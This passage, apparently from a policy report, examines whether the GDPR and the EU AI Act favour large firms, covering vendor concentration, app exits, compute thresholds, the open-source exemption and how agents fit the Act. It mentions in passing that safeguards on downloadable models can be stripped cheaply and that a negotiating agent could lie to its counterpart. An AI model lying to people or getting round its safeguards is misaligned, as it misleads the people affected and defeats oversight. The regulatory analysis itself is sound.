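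An AI law could have a similar effect if it required a seller to document every supplier. A company that trains, hosts and sells its own model would have little to document. A start-up that combined a downloaded model with rented servers and another company's safety filter would have to get information from each supplier, and the model's developer might not reply.

Access to regulators matters because somebody has to decide what satisfies a neutral rule. Strong firms can lobby over the guidance on how to follow the rule, even though the rule itself names no technology for them to lobby over. A large developer can send engineers to every consultation and show officials how its safeguards work, and those safeguards may then become the example everyone else has to match.

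The GDPR also gives multinational firms some choice of regulator. They deal mainly with the authority in the country where they put their European headquarters, and Johnson notes that they may prefer a country whose authority they think is weak. A shop with one branch in Lyon has no such choice. The large fines on Amazon, Meta and Google suggest that this choice hasn't protected the largest firms very well. The evidence on access is also thinner than the evidence on costs.

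Cautious customers can hurt a small firm even if it complies fully with the rule. Peukert and colleagues suggest that a website that can't judge how carefully its suppliers handle data can protect itself by using fewer suppliers, or by choosing large ones that have the resources to survive a legal dispute. Similarly, a hospital that is liable for the AI it uses might buy from the best-known laboratory because it can't check whether a small developer's model is just as safe.

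### Which suppliers did websites drop?

Websites use outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors and show videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used. They scanned the sites just before the GDPR took effect and then repeatedly until the end of 2018, using a connection that made the scans look like visits from France.

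They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally between ten firms scores 10 × 10², or 1,000. The index rises when large firms gain share from small ones.

| Change since just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | About the same |
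| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +0.6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites mostly kept the largest vendors. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped only one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration among the remaining vendors would have fallen by 6%.

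The rise in concentration was about as large on websites with a privacy pop-up as on those without one. Johnson and colleagues infer that the websites' choices caused the rise, rather than visitors refusing consent to unfamiliar companies. This fits the idea that websites were cautious customers, though they may also have kept Google simply because its product earned them more.

Peukert and colleagues studied the same industry with a larger sample of over 110,000 websites, and data from the twelve months before the GDPR and the six months after. They found a much smaller effect. Google's market share rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, and concentration rose by 1.7%. The number of websites using Google's services fell by about 2.4%, but its competitors as a group lost more. Google's share rose by 1.4 points in visitor analytics and fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players.

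The two studies differ partly because Peukert and colleagues used scans made from California, where a website might not apply European rules to a visitor. They also defined market shares differently and adjusted for existing trends. In both studies, Google gained ground on its rivals in advertising just after the GDPR took effect, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how it is measured.

It is also unclear why most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018. Websites may have found lawful ways to use small vendors. They may also have noticed that nobody was punishing them, since regulators did not fine this industry until the end of 2020. If weak enforcement was the reason, the temporary rise in concentration is a poor guide to what a well-enforced rule would do.

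### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to see whether the GDPR kept products off the market.

Their theory assumes that a developer will launch an app only if its expected revenue exceeds its cost. Suppose an app would cost €10,000 to develop and bring in €12,000. If a privacy law adds €1,000 to the cost and takes €1,500 from the revenue, the developer would spend €11,000 to earn €10,500, so they would not launch the app. If the app already exists, the developer has already spent the €10,000 and only has to compare future revenue with the €1,000 needed to comply, so they will probably keep the app. Higher costs should therefore discourage many new apps but remove only the existing ones that earn very little.

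Before the GDPR took effect, about 100,000 apps left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when it did. Around a third of all apps disappeared within three quarters, though they accounted for only about 3% of use. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

The apps that were never released may matter more than the ones that left. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not predict which apps would succeed, because otherwise the higher cost would have stopped only the apps that nobody wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the long-run loss to consumers is about a third of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

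In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused the exits. They argue that Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store at about the same time, so many of the developers who left did not choose to. Apple had been removing outdated apps from its store all along, and the total number of apps there barely changed in the months around the GDPR's start. Janßen and colleagues had thought Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the exits, but Kollnig and Binns say Janßen's team overlooked this clear-out, which Google had announced in December 2017.

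This criticism weakens the figures for exits more than those for new apps, because Google's clear-out can't explain why the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But something other than the GDPR might have affected both stores. The number of new apps was already falling in the second half of 2017, and developers' online discussion of the GDPR didn't peak until it took effect.

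A survey of 650 German app developers gives some evidence that doesn't depend on either store's policies. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect. It suggests that the GDPR discouraged developers from offering some apps, even if it didn't remove a third of apps.

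None of this directly shows that the largest app developers gained, because Janßen and colleagues measured the number of apps and their use, not their developers' market shares.

### Smaller effects, opposite effects and privacy gains

Other research mostly points in the same direction, though the size of the effect varies widely. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the GDPR had improved privacy modestly, while its costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms. Johnson describes a British study in which 12% fewer firms entered and 13% more left in industries that got more attention from the privacy regulator. These effects are substantial but much smaller than those in the app study.

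CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper by the French privacy regulator, argues that the regulation's costs may be lower than industry sometimes claims. It cites a study in which European technology firms' profits fell by only 2.1% and their sales did not fall. CNIL enforces the GDPR and so has a reason to defend it, but it accepts that large firms can comply more easily. It also warns against applying results from online advertising to the whole economy, because few other industries depend so heavily on personal data.

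By contrast, *Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang, 2025) reports that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies in the EU between 2015 and 2020, and that it affected large companies more. The decline began before the EU passed the law, so it may reflect companies preparing for the GDPR or something unrelated. The result is still plausible, because social media companies' business depends on collecting data, and large ones have more to lose from limits on collection than small ones do.

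In all these studies, it was hard to find firms that the GDPR didn't affect. The regulation covers foreign companies that serve Europeans, and many others changed their practices anyway. Peukert and colleagues found that even websites with no European owner or audience made slightly fewer connections to outside vendors. Piracy websites, which tend to ignore the law, were one useful comparison and showed no significant change. This makes it more likely that the GDPR caused the drop elsewhere.

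A fair judgement also has to count the privacy that the GDPR protected. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the law took effect to about 44% afterwards, although it was already falling. Johnson cites evidence that by the GDPR's second year, European firms were storing 26% less data on Microsoft's cloud service than if they had followed the American trend. Some of the lost apps and vendors may have depended on practices that the law was meant to stop, in which case their loss is a benefit.

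The gains were uneven, though. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in how many contained trackers from other companies, and a few large companies still controlled most of the tracking. A country can have both high compliance costs and weak enforcement if careful firms pay for lawyers and paperwork while others ignore the rules, although CNIL argues that critics can't complain of both. In the German survey, 85% of developers complained of administrative burdens. An AI law that mainly required documents nobody checked could also burden small developers without making anyone much safer.

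### Should small developers be exempt?

The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt them. As passed in 2016, the GDPR excused organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, unless their data use was risky, was more than occasional or involved sensitive information. These conditions removed most of the benefit, because even a small firm uses its employees' data every month to pay them.

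A full exemption for small developers helps them more than a partial one but creates a sudden jump in cost. Suppose an AI law that costs each developer €1 million to comply with applied only to those with revenue of at least €10 million. A developer with revenue of €9.9 million would pay nothing, but another €100,000 in sales would cost it €1 million. To avoid that, it might turn customers away or split itself into two companies. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties and counting the revenue of companies under the same owner together.

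The safety problem is more serious. In data protection, a firm's size is a rough guide to how much harm it can do, since a bakery usually holds data on fewer people than a bank. In AI, size is a much worse guide. Ten people could download a capable open-weight model, train it further to break into computer networks and publish the result. They might have no revenue, but their model would be as dangerous as if a large company had released it, and anyone could copy it.

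A better exemption would cover duties that cost a lot and prevent little harm. If €700,000 of the €1 million bill went on general documentation and €300,000 on tests for dangerous abilities, the law could excuse small developers from the documentation only. The small developer in the table would then pay 6% of its revenue instead of 20%. If a public body did the tests for free, the developer would pay almost nothing. It would still have to delay or change a model that failed, which could cost more than the tests.

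Exemptions also do little to reassure cautious customers. A hospital that remains liable for the AI it uses may trust an exempt developer less than one that must follow the whole law. Small developers might then comply in full just to win customers, and the exemption would save them nothing. A public test result that the hospital could rely on would help them more.

### How to tell whether an AI rule has this effect

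Researchers could find out whether an AI rule favours large firms, but they would need to collect the right data.

| What to record | Possible sign that the rule favours large firms | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Fewer small developers release a first model, while large ones release as many as before | Training a competitive model has become more expensive |
| Exit | Small developers close or withdraw models when the rule takes effect | A download site or cloud company removed the models |
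| Release choices | Small developers stop publishing weights or start building on a large company's API | They have found a more profitable business |
| Compliance cost by firm size | The cost takes a larger share of small firms' revenue | Firms count safety work that they would have done anyway |
| Customers' choices | Customers who drop one of two suppliers usually keep the larger one | The larger supplier has a better model |

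The records should start well before the rule takes effect. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the GDPR, taken in the final two days before it took effect, so they couldn't observe earlier trends themselves. Researchers should also record how much people use each model, because losing a thousand models that nobody used matters less than never getting one that would have been popular.

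A size threshold has other problems, but it would make the rule's effects easier to study. Developers just above and just below the threshold should be otherwise mostly similar, so any difference that appears between them after the rule takes effect would probably be due to the rule. Economists studying the GDPR had few such comparisons. The comparison would not work if developers had stayed small to avoid the threshold.

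Some of the most useful data would have to come from the companies that distribute models. Kollnig and Binns concluded that nobody could separate the effects of the GDPR from those of Google's clear-out without more data from Google. A law could require large download sites and cloud companies to record whether a model's developer withdrew it or they removed it themselves.

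## How neutral is the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is fairly neutral in its rules for AI systems but openly not neutral in its rules for the largest models. Its drafters had promised a neutral law. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) examines nine documents from the debate, including the 2021 proposal, in which the European Commission wanted a definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible".

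### From systems to models

The proposal regulated AI systems. The final Act defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. As Meyers and colleagues point out, this definition applies whether a system follows logical rules, learned from labelled examples or learned by trial and error.

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants among high-risk systems. A CV-sorting program is high-risk whether it runs on a downloaded model or a hosted one. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and most other systems face no extra requirements.

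OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and it didn't fit this approach. People could use it for almost anything, so it had no single purpose to classify. The model behind it was also separate from the chatbot, so other companies could build their own products on the same model.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. Legislators added these rules, rather than leaving all the responsibility with whoever sold the finished system, to stop model developers and system companies blaming each other. According to Meyers and colleagues, system companies argued that they couldn't answer for flaws in models they hadn't developed, and model developers argued that they couldn't answer for risks that arose only in other companies' products.

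France, Germany and Italy objected in 2023 that stricter rules for some of these models would violate the Act's neutrality, because the Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology. Industry groups made the same complaint. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had already called the Act non-neutral because it covered much more than machine learning. Ojanen replies that singling out machine learning would have made the law more technology-specific. He concludes that groups on all sides used neutrality as a pretext for their own interests without defining it.

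The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is mostly neutral. It applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers downloads as well as APIs.

### Who owes what

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, a software company uses it to build a CV-sorting program, and a supermarket chain uses the program to hire staff. The Act calls the laboratory the provider of the model, the software company the provider of the high-risk system, and the supermarket the deployer. (Agents fit these roles less easily, since they can take on tasks that nobody planned.)

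The software company has the most to do. It must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and security. The supermarket must follow the instructions, monitor the program and report serious incidents. The laboratory's duties depend on its model:

| Duty of the model's provider | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, free and open-source | Model with "systemic risk" |
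|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

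The Act places fewer duties on providers of open models, unless a model has systemic risk, meaning that it could cause harm on a large scale. In that case, its provider has the same duties however it releases the model.

### How much computation makes a model a systemic risk?

The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers usually estimate the total like this:

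Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words that the model learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

The table applies the formula to two open-weight models from 2024, using their developers' published figures. DeepSeek's model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

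| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Llama's training compute is well over the Act's threshold, while that of DeepSeek's model is a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Llama on most benchmarks.

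A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission. The developer can argue that the model lacks the capabilities that would make it a systemic risk, but under the Act this argument should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can change the threshold without a new law.

The threshold has some practical advantages. Defenders cited by Meyers and colleagues say that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, that developers can measure compute early, and that outsiders can verify it. Early notification is especially useful for open weights, because regulators can do little once the developer has published them. The Act's recitals give this reason for requiring it.

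### What the threshold misses

Distillation (training one model on another's answers) can pass on abilities using a fraction of the original compute. Suppose a developer uses Llama to generate a trillion tokens of examples, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the examples takes two operations per parameter for each token, or about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the small model takes another 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold because it leaves out the compute used to train Llama.

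The small model wouldn't have all of Llama's abilities, but Meyers and colleagues argue that it would probably inherit some of the risks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the rules for general-purpose models deal with part of this problem. They would treat the small model as part of the original model's life cycle if Meta distilled it, but not if another company did, so different duties could apply to two identical small models.

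Developers can also make a small model very good at one task by training it on carefully chosen data. A model specialized in hacking, for example, could do serious harm without being much use for anything else.

The threshold also doesn't count the computation a model uses at run time. Many newer models can work through a problem for minutes or hours, and often do better with more time. A model's training compute is the same whether its user gives it a minute or a day to try to break into a network. A host can limit how long its model works on a task, but nobody can impose a limit on a downloaded copy.

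The threshold can also be too strict. The Act targets models that match the most advanced ones of their time. Llama 3.1 was close to that level in 2024 and is far below it now, but the presumption still applies to it.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold, which they consider technologically neutral, easier to measure and harder to game. It would be neutral only in its wording, because it would tend to miss open-weight models. Nobody knows how many people use a downloaded model, whereas a company that hosts a model can count its customers. The threshold would also rank a popular app for diagnosing leaf disease above a hacking model with fifty users.

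### What counts as open source?

Publishing the weights isn't enough to qualify for the exemption. The developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission's guidelines give examples of what this rules out:

| Licence or payment term | Does the model still qualify? |
|---|---|
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
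| No redistribution | No |
| Extra restrictions on companies with many users | No |
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
| Users must pay for access, or for support they can't do without | No |
| Users can buy optional support | Yes |

The smaller versions of Llama 3.1 fall below the compute threshold, and anyone can download them free of charge. But Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. Under the guidelines, this clause disqualifies the models from the open-source exemption, even though only a handful of companies are that large.

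These conditions make more sense as a trade, in which developers who share their work freely get less paperwork, than as a response to danger. A research-only licence, for example, doesn't make a model any easier to misuse. Two duties remain because published weights don't show what data the developer used or whether the developer respected copyright.

The same reasoning explains why the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Open weights can replace some documentation, since other companies can examine the model themselves, but they don't make the model less able to help with an attack. Ending the exemption for dangerous models is reasonable, but using training compute to end it for Llama and not for DeepSeek's model is harder to justify.

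Above the threshold, open-weight developers also have duties they can hardly fulfil after publication, such as reporting incidents and protecting the model's weights. Meyers and colleagues warn that these duties may discourage developers from releasing models openly. The Act doesn't ban open release, but developers have to satisfy regulators about risks they will no longer control.

### When does a modifier become a provider?

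Many companies take an open-weight model and train it further. The Commission's guidelines generally treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. (The guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.)

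Suppose a hospital trains Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of medical records. By the formula above, this takes about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.006% of the compute used to train the original model. The hospital would need more than five trillion tokens to reach a third of that compute.

This spares the hospital from documenting and testing a model it barely changed. But removing a model's safeguards also takes little compute, so someone who publishes a version of Llama that never refuses a request would stay far below the limit. The limit depends on how much compute the modifier used, which is a poor guide to how much more dangerous the model became. The guidelines call the limit only "indicative", so the Commission has some room to treat such a case differently.

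The Act handles changes to AI systems better. A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, becomes its provider regardless of how much computation the change takes. The test depends on the system's new purpose, and it works equally well for downloaded and hosted models.

### What changed in 2026?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the requirements for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. It did not change the compute threshold or the open-source exemption for models.

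One amendment adapts a duty to how a developer releases its AI. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably allow it and lack reasonable safeguards. If users get around the safeguards, the provider must respond, but what counts as reasonable depends on the "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A provider that runs its system through a website might have to follow up reports of misuse, which a provider of downloadable software often couldn't do.

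This approach is closer to neutral in effect than a single list of safeguards would be. But the ban covers only misuse that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and it is unclear what counts as significant. Users can disable the safety filter in some downloadable image generators by deleting a line or two of code. If courts consider that significant, a flimsy filter may be enough to comply. If they don't, developers may be unable to offer such software lawfully.

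Other changes depend on how companies divide the work. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the model. National authorities generally supervise the rest. A start-up that builds a tutoring program on a downloaded model would therefore answer to a national authority, while a company that made both the model and an identical program would answer to the AI Office. This could help or hurt the start-up, depending on how active its national authority is. Many countries were slow to set up their side of the system. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point.

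The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI model, setting out what information and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A company with a hosted API already has a contract with every customer and can add these terms to it, while an open-weight developer may not know who has downloaded its model. Regulators may accept standard terms published with the weights. If they don't, companies building high-risk systems will have a strong reason to choose a hosted model, even if the open one is just as safe.

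### Can the Act reach open-weight developers abroad?

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. 高 explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing to provide information.

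The EU AI Act covers a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights for Europeans to download. If the model is below the compute threshold and has a qualifying licence, the laboratory needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Above the threshold, the laboratory has the full set of duties and must appoint a representative in the EU.

These duties would be harder to enforce against an open-weight developer than against a foreign host. If a host ignored the rules, the Commission could order it to stop serving European customers and check that it had complied. If an open-weight developer ignored them, the Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but Europeans who already had copies could keep using them. A fine would also be hard to collect from a laboratory with no money or staff in Europe. The Commission has more influence over developers that also sell API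 access to Europeans, as Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories do, because those developers could lose their European business.

Meyers and colleagues find that the Act hardly considers the websites and cloud companies that distribute models, although the Commission could try to act through them. The Act defines a "distributor" as somebody who makes an AI system available, but a site like Hugging Face mostly offers models. Treating the site as the provider would also make little sense, because it can't document how somebody else trained a model.

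A foreign developer can also state clearly that its model is not for the EU market. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it could leave a small European company responsible for documenting a model it didn't train.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size will probably concentrate on a few large developers, and those that host their models are easier to supervise.

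### Did leaving neutrality improve the Act?

Ojanen thinks the EU AI Act's special rules for general-purpose models helped it last. A law that classified systems only by their intended purpose would have been badly out of date once these models arrived, and the special rules brought them within the Act's scope. Ojanen concludes that neutrality and durability are different things, and that a technology-specific rule can help a law last if it widens what the law covers.

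The 2026 amendments give this view some support. Legislators left the model rules almost untouched but had to reopen the list of banned uses to deal with AI-generated sexual images. Civil society groups had warned in 2021 that the Commission would have no power to update that list itself. The postponed rules for high-risk systems were also among the more neutral parts of the Act. They set general requirements and left the details to technical standards, which were late, and such requirements can't do much until someone has worked out what will satisfy them.

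The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules for only four months, so this is still a short test. Ojanen's argument also supports having rules for models more than it supports the compute threshold. The Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, and legislators could have identified systemic risk the same way, by testing for dangerous abilities. Such tests would have been slower and easier to dispute than a FLOP count, but they would not have treated Llama and DeepSeek's model differently because of the compute used to train them.

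Meyers and colleagues are more concerned that the Act assumes a simple chain, in which one company makes a model, another builds a system on it and a third uses the system. In practice, developers train models on each other's outputs, and a single product may combine several models. They argue for "value-chain neutrality", meaning the law should not favour one way of dividing up the work without a good reason.

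Their best evidence is about incident reporting. The provider of an ordinary model has no duty to report serious incidents, even if people have died. The provider of a model with systemic risk must tell the authorities, but doesn't have to tell the other companies that have built products on the model. If one hospital discovered that a model gave dangerous advice about drug doses, another hospital using a different product based on that model might never hear about it. This gap exists for both open and hosted models, but a host can at least fix the model for everyone.

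The Act is less rigid than this criticism suggests. A company's role can change when it modifies a system, the Commission can revise its guidelines, and the new ban on sexual images takes account of how a provider releases its software. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the CERRE project, also have an interest in how the law treats companies that host other developers' models. But that doesn't undermine the criticism, because closer attention to these hosts could well mean more duties for them.

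The two assessments are compatible. Legislators were right to regulate models as well as their uses, since a law covering only uses would have imposed few duties on the developer of a model that could help with serious attacks. But they relied on training compute to decide which models were dangerous, and on a fixed set of roles to decide who should act. The Commission can correct the first choice fairly easily, because it can already move the threshold and designate individual models. Changing the roles would require amending the Act again.

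## Do agents fit rules written for models and systems?

The AI Act's fixed roles are especially hard to apply to agents, which the Act never mentions. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for companies, says the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and the interface people use makes it an AI system too, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

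*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the omission as deliberate. Legislators defined AI systems by function so that they wouldn't need a new definition for each new way of building one. Agents are a good test of that approach because they came into wide use after legislators wrote the Act.

### One agent, two sets of rules

When a company builds an agent on another developer's model, the Act gives the model's developer the duties for general-purpose models and the company the duties for AI systems, as Nannini and colleagues explain. Whoever uses the agent may also have a deployer's duties.

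The duties for the system depend on what the agent is for. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to every agent. Since August 2026, an agent that deals with people has also had to make clear that it is an AI. The strict high-risk requirements, due from December 2027, will cover a recruitment agent that screens CVs, but not an accounting agent that checks and pays invoices, unless it also judges whether people are creditworthy.

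The duties for the model depend on whether it has systemic risk. In deciding this, the Commission can consider the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, as well as its training compute. Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that these developers are expected under the code to test a model as part of an agent that uses tools over a long task, and to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

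The criterion about tools is easier to apply to a hosted model than to a downloaded one. A host may supply tools such as a web browser and a program for running code, and the Commission can check which ones it supplies. A downloaded model has whatever tools its users connect to it. A fairer criterion would be which tools a model can use well, since a tester can measure that for either kind.

### A workshop's purchasing agent

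Suppose a twelve-person furniture workshop in Ghent wants an agent to buy its materials. An employee downloads an open-weight model and connects it to a search engine, an email account and a payment card, all provided by other companies. The agent checks the stock, asks suppliers for quotes and places orders.

The workshop built the agent for its own use, so it is both the system's provider and its deployer. Buying timber is not a high-risk use. The table shows who would be responsible for each task and what would change if the workshop used a closed model through its developer's API instead.

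| Task | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Model's developer | Model's developer |
| Document the model | Developer, unless the open-source exemption applies | Developer |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Developer, if the model has systemic risk | Developer, if the model has systemic risk |
| Tell suppliers' staff that they are dealing with an AI | Workshop | Workshop |
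| Limit spending and approve large orders | No duty under the Act; the workshop can choose to | No duty under the Act; the workshop can choose to |
| Record what the agent does | No duty; only the workshop can see all of it | No duty; the workshop can see all of it, and the host sees the requests |
| Report a serious incident | Developer, if the model has systemic risk, but it may never hear of the incident | Developer, if the model has systemic risk; its logs may help |
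| Install a corrected model | Workshop, if it chooses to | Host, for every customer |

The companies that provide the search engine, email account and payment card have no duties under the AI Act here, though other laws apply to them.

Switching to a hosted model hardly changes the workshop's legal duties. The main practical gain is that the host might notice a problem, such as a fraudster tricking purchasing agents with fake invoices, by spotting the pattern across thousands of customers. The workshop would also lose some control, because the host could replace the model over a weekend and the agent might then order differently.

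Purchasing agents can go wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

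If the workshop's agent ordered 4,000 sheets of plywood instead of 40, probably nobody would have broken the AI Act. That is defensible, since the workshop chose the agent, gave it the card and would bear most of the loss. The Commission is right that the Act covers this agent, but the Act requires little more of the workshop than telling suppliers that they are writing to an AI.

### When the agent changes jobs

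Now suppose the owner types, "Find us a temporary carpenter for next week." The agent finds five candidates, ranks them and writes to the best one. Nobody has altered the software, but selecting job applicants is a high-risk use. Once the rules for such uses apply, the workshop could need a risk management system, technical documentation and human oversight.

Meyers and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents could keep moving in and out of the high-risk categories as their tasks change. The rules might then change from one task to the next, which would make them hard to follow. Or the provider might apply the high-risk rules to everything, in which case the workshop would have to meet the standards for hiring even when it used the agent to buy screws. The Act's "general-purpose AI system" category may suit these agents better, but it contains few rules.

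The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address part of the problem for companies that sell agents. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a general-purpose system will count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant instructions and contracts. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertised an agent to "run your whole office" therefore couldn't avoid the rules by forbidding recruitment uses in the small print.

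If the seller had properly excluded recruitment and the workshop used the agent for it anyway, the workshop could become the provider of a high-risk system. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help in such cases, for example with documentation and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the system for high-risk use. A small firm could therefore take on a provider's duties by giving an agent one careless instruction, and have no right to help from the company that built it.

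A seller could prevent this by making its agent refuse to rank job applicants. A workshop that builds its own agent on a downloaded model would have to add that restriction itself, and might not know that it should.

### Actions, suppliers and the deployer's choices

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes most sense when there is a right answer. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays either finds them or doesn't. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, where no single decision is clearly correct because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Meyers and colleagues make a similar objection, using the example of an agent that could get its user a better deal by lying to the other side. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal whether it had lied.

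Nannini and colleagues suggest that providers first list every action the agent can take in the outside world, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, then work out which laws apply. The workshop's list would be short, because its agent only reads prices, sends emails and spends money. The list would also be much the same for a downloaded model as for a hosted one, so this method is fairly neutral.

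Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the EU AI Act if their behaviour drifts during use in ways the provider can't trace. An agent's behaviour might drift, for example, because it remembers past results and adjusts. The Act treats some unplanned changes as substantial modifications, which require a new assessment, and a provider that can't trace the changes can't tell whether its agent needs one. This may not be a serious flaw in the Act, since job applicants, for example, have good reason not to want an untraceable agent to decide on their applications.

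Agents can also depend on many suppliers. If the workshop's agent became high-risk, the workshop might need written agreements with the model's developer and all three service companies. Meyers and colleagues point out that small providers may have trouble getting every supplier to agree, even with standard terms from the AI Office. They also note that some supply chains form only when a user makes a request. If an agent can choose a new tool mid-task, nobody can have signed an agreement with that tool's supplier in advance.

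Their broader objection is that the Act puts most of the burden on providers, although much of an agent's risk comes from the deployer. Suppose two workshops buy the same agent. One gives it a card with a €200 limit and approves every order, while the other connects it to the company's main bank account. The provider has the same duties in both cases, but the second agent can do far more damage. If the agent is high-risk, the provider could require a spending limit in its instructions, which deployers have to follow. Otherwise, the second workshop can ignore such an instruction without breaking the Act.

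But shifting all the duties to deployers would be a mistake. The workshop couldn't do much about a model's tendency to repeat private information from its training data, which Gardhouse and colleagues give as an example of a problem that is easier to fix in the model.

### The July 2026 break-in

All these examples involve deployed agents. But in July 2026, agents caused harm while their developer was still testing them.

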